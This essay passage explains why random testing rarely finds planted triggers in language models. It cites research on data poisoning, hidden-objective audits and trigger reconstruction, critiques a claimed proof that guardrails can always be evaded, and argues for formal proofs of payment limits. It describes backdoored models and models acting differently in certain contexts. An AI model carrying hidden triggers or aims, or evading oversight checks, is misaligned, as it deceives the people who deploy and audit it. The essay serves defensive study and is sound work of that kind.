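If a behaviour appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95 per cent chance. A planted trigger can be far rarer, because the attacker can choose something that nobody else would type and, already knowing it, needs only one attempt to use it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token sequences. If each test prompt contained a thousand of these sequences and a computer ran a million prompts a second, testing every sequence would take about 300 million years.

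Adaptive testing works by learning from the target's responses, so it helps little if the model gives no sign that an attempt was close.

Planting a trigger may take little effort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper's main trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the number might differ for more complicated behaviour.

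Work on detection suggests that testers need more than query access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query it failed. A rare trigger might have been harder to find than this hidden aim.

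Microsoft researchers found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so an auditor can sometimes reconstruct the trigger by getting the model to reproduce parts of them. The method requires access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A company that rents its model can't use this method, so the shop has to rely on its supplier's checks and on tight permissions for its agent.

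Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the expected harm from severe misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts is low, but acknowledges that such misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and lead author of the agency's taxonomy of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that a working attack always exists against systems based on language models, even when testers find none. After a peer-reviewed journal published the result, NIST announced it in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails (Vassilev's term for safeguards) is robust against every adversarial prompt.

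The paper assumes that a company's policy divides all possible prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding a harmless sentence. The paper also treats every guardrail as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof the program can verify.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print one letter a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text. The argument has four steps:

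1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
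3. This program is short, because it needs only some fixed instructions and the number n. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that provably has no short program. This is impossible, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

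The four steps don't prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. The theorem would also hold for a chatbot that blocked every prompt, even though nobody could jailbreak it. A proof of the conclusion would have to show that no guardrail can stop all harmful requests while letting useful ones through.

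Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the paper adds a version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. Testers could in principle try every prompt in such a set, but a model that accepts a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000,000 possible prompts of that length alone. Vassilev is right that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all, though this is a point about sampling and doesn't depend on Gödel.

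Even if the conclusion is true, it means only that a working attack exists, not that we know whether an attacker would need 300 attempts or 300 billion to find one, or how much harm it would do. If an attack costs £10,000 to find and yields a single £80 refund, the shop has little to fear unless the attacker can reuse the attack. The result also assumes that guardrails work by evaluating prompts, which the shop's payment service, with its £100 limit, does not do.

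NIST concludes from the paper that red teams should keep looking for new attacks, developers should keep updating guardrails against them, and organisations should be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is good advice, but the best evidence for it is experimental, such as Nasr and colleagues' success against 12 published defences. Microsoft's red team had already adopted much the same aim based on its own tests.

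*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related limit that does concern forbidden actions. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. One program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether such a number exists, so the gatekeeper couldn't tell whether the program was safe. More generally, watching a program will reveal a forbidden action if it happens, but no set of rules based on checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one.

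Pérez-Acle states that these are worst-case results and do not give a probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem was adversarial rather than typical. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, without classifying the rest.

### What a proof can exclude

In formal verification, engineers prove that a piece of ordinary software has a stated property on every input the proof covers, and a program checks the proof. This work has traditionally been slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

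Suppose engineers prove that single-threaded programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing alone could not establish this, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years. Engineers can prove it for every input by reasoning about the code. For example, if a program always checks that a memory location is inside its reserved area before writing to it, the write is safe whatever the input contains. The proof therefore also rules out a hidden trigger that causes a memory error on any input up to that size.

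A clean result doesn't cover inputs larger than those checked, programs with several threads, or other kinds of flaw. Software with no memory errors can still send a refund to the wrong person if nobody has stated and proved the rule against it.

The shop could have someone prove that its payment service never pays more than £100 without staff approval, and never refunds an order unless the customer who placed it asked for a refund. If the proof's assumptions were true, both guarantees would hold whatever a stranger wrote to the agent, and whether or not the model could tell when it was being tested. The shop would still have to test and monitor the agent's replies, because nobody can yet define "never misleads a customer" precisely enough to prove it.
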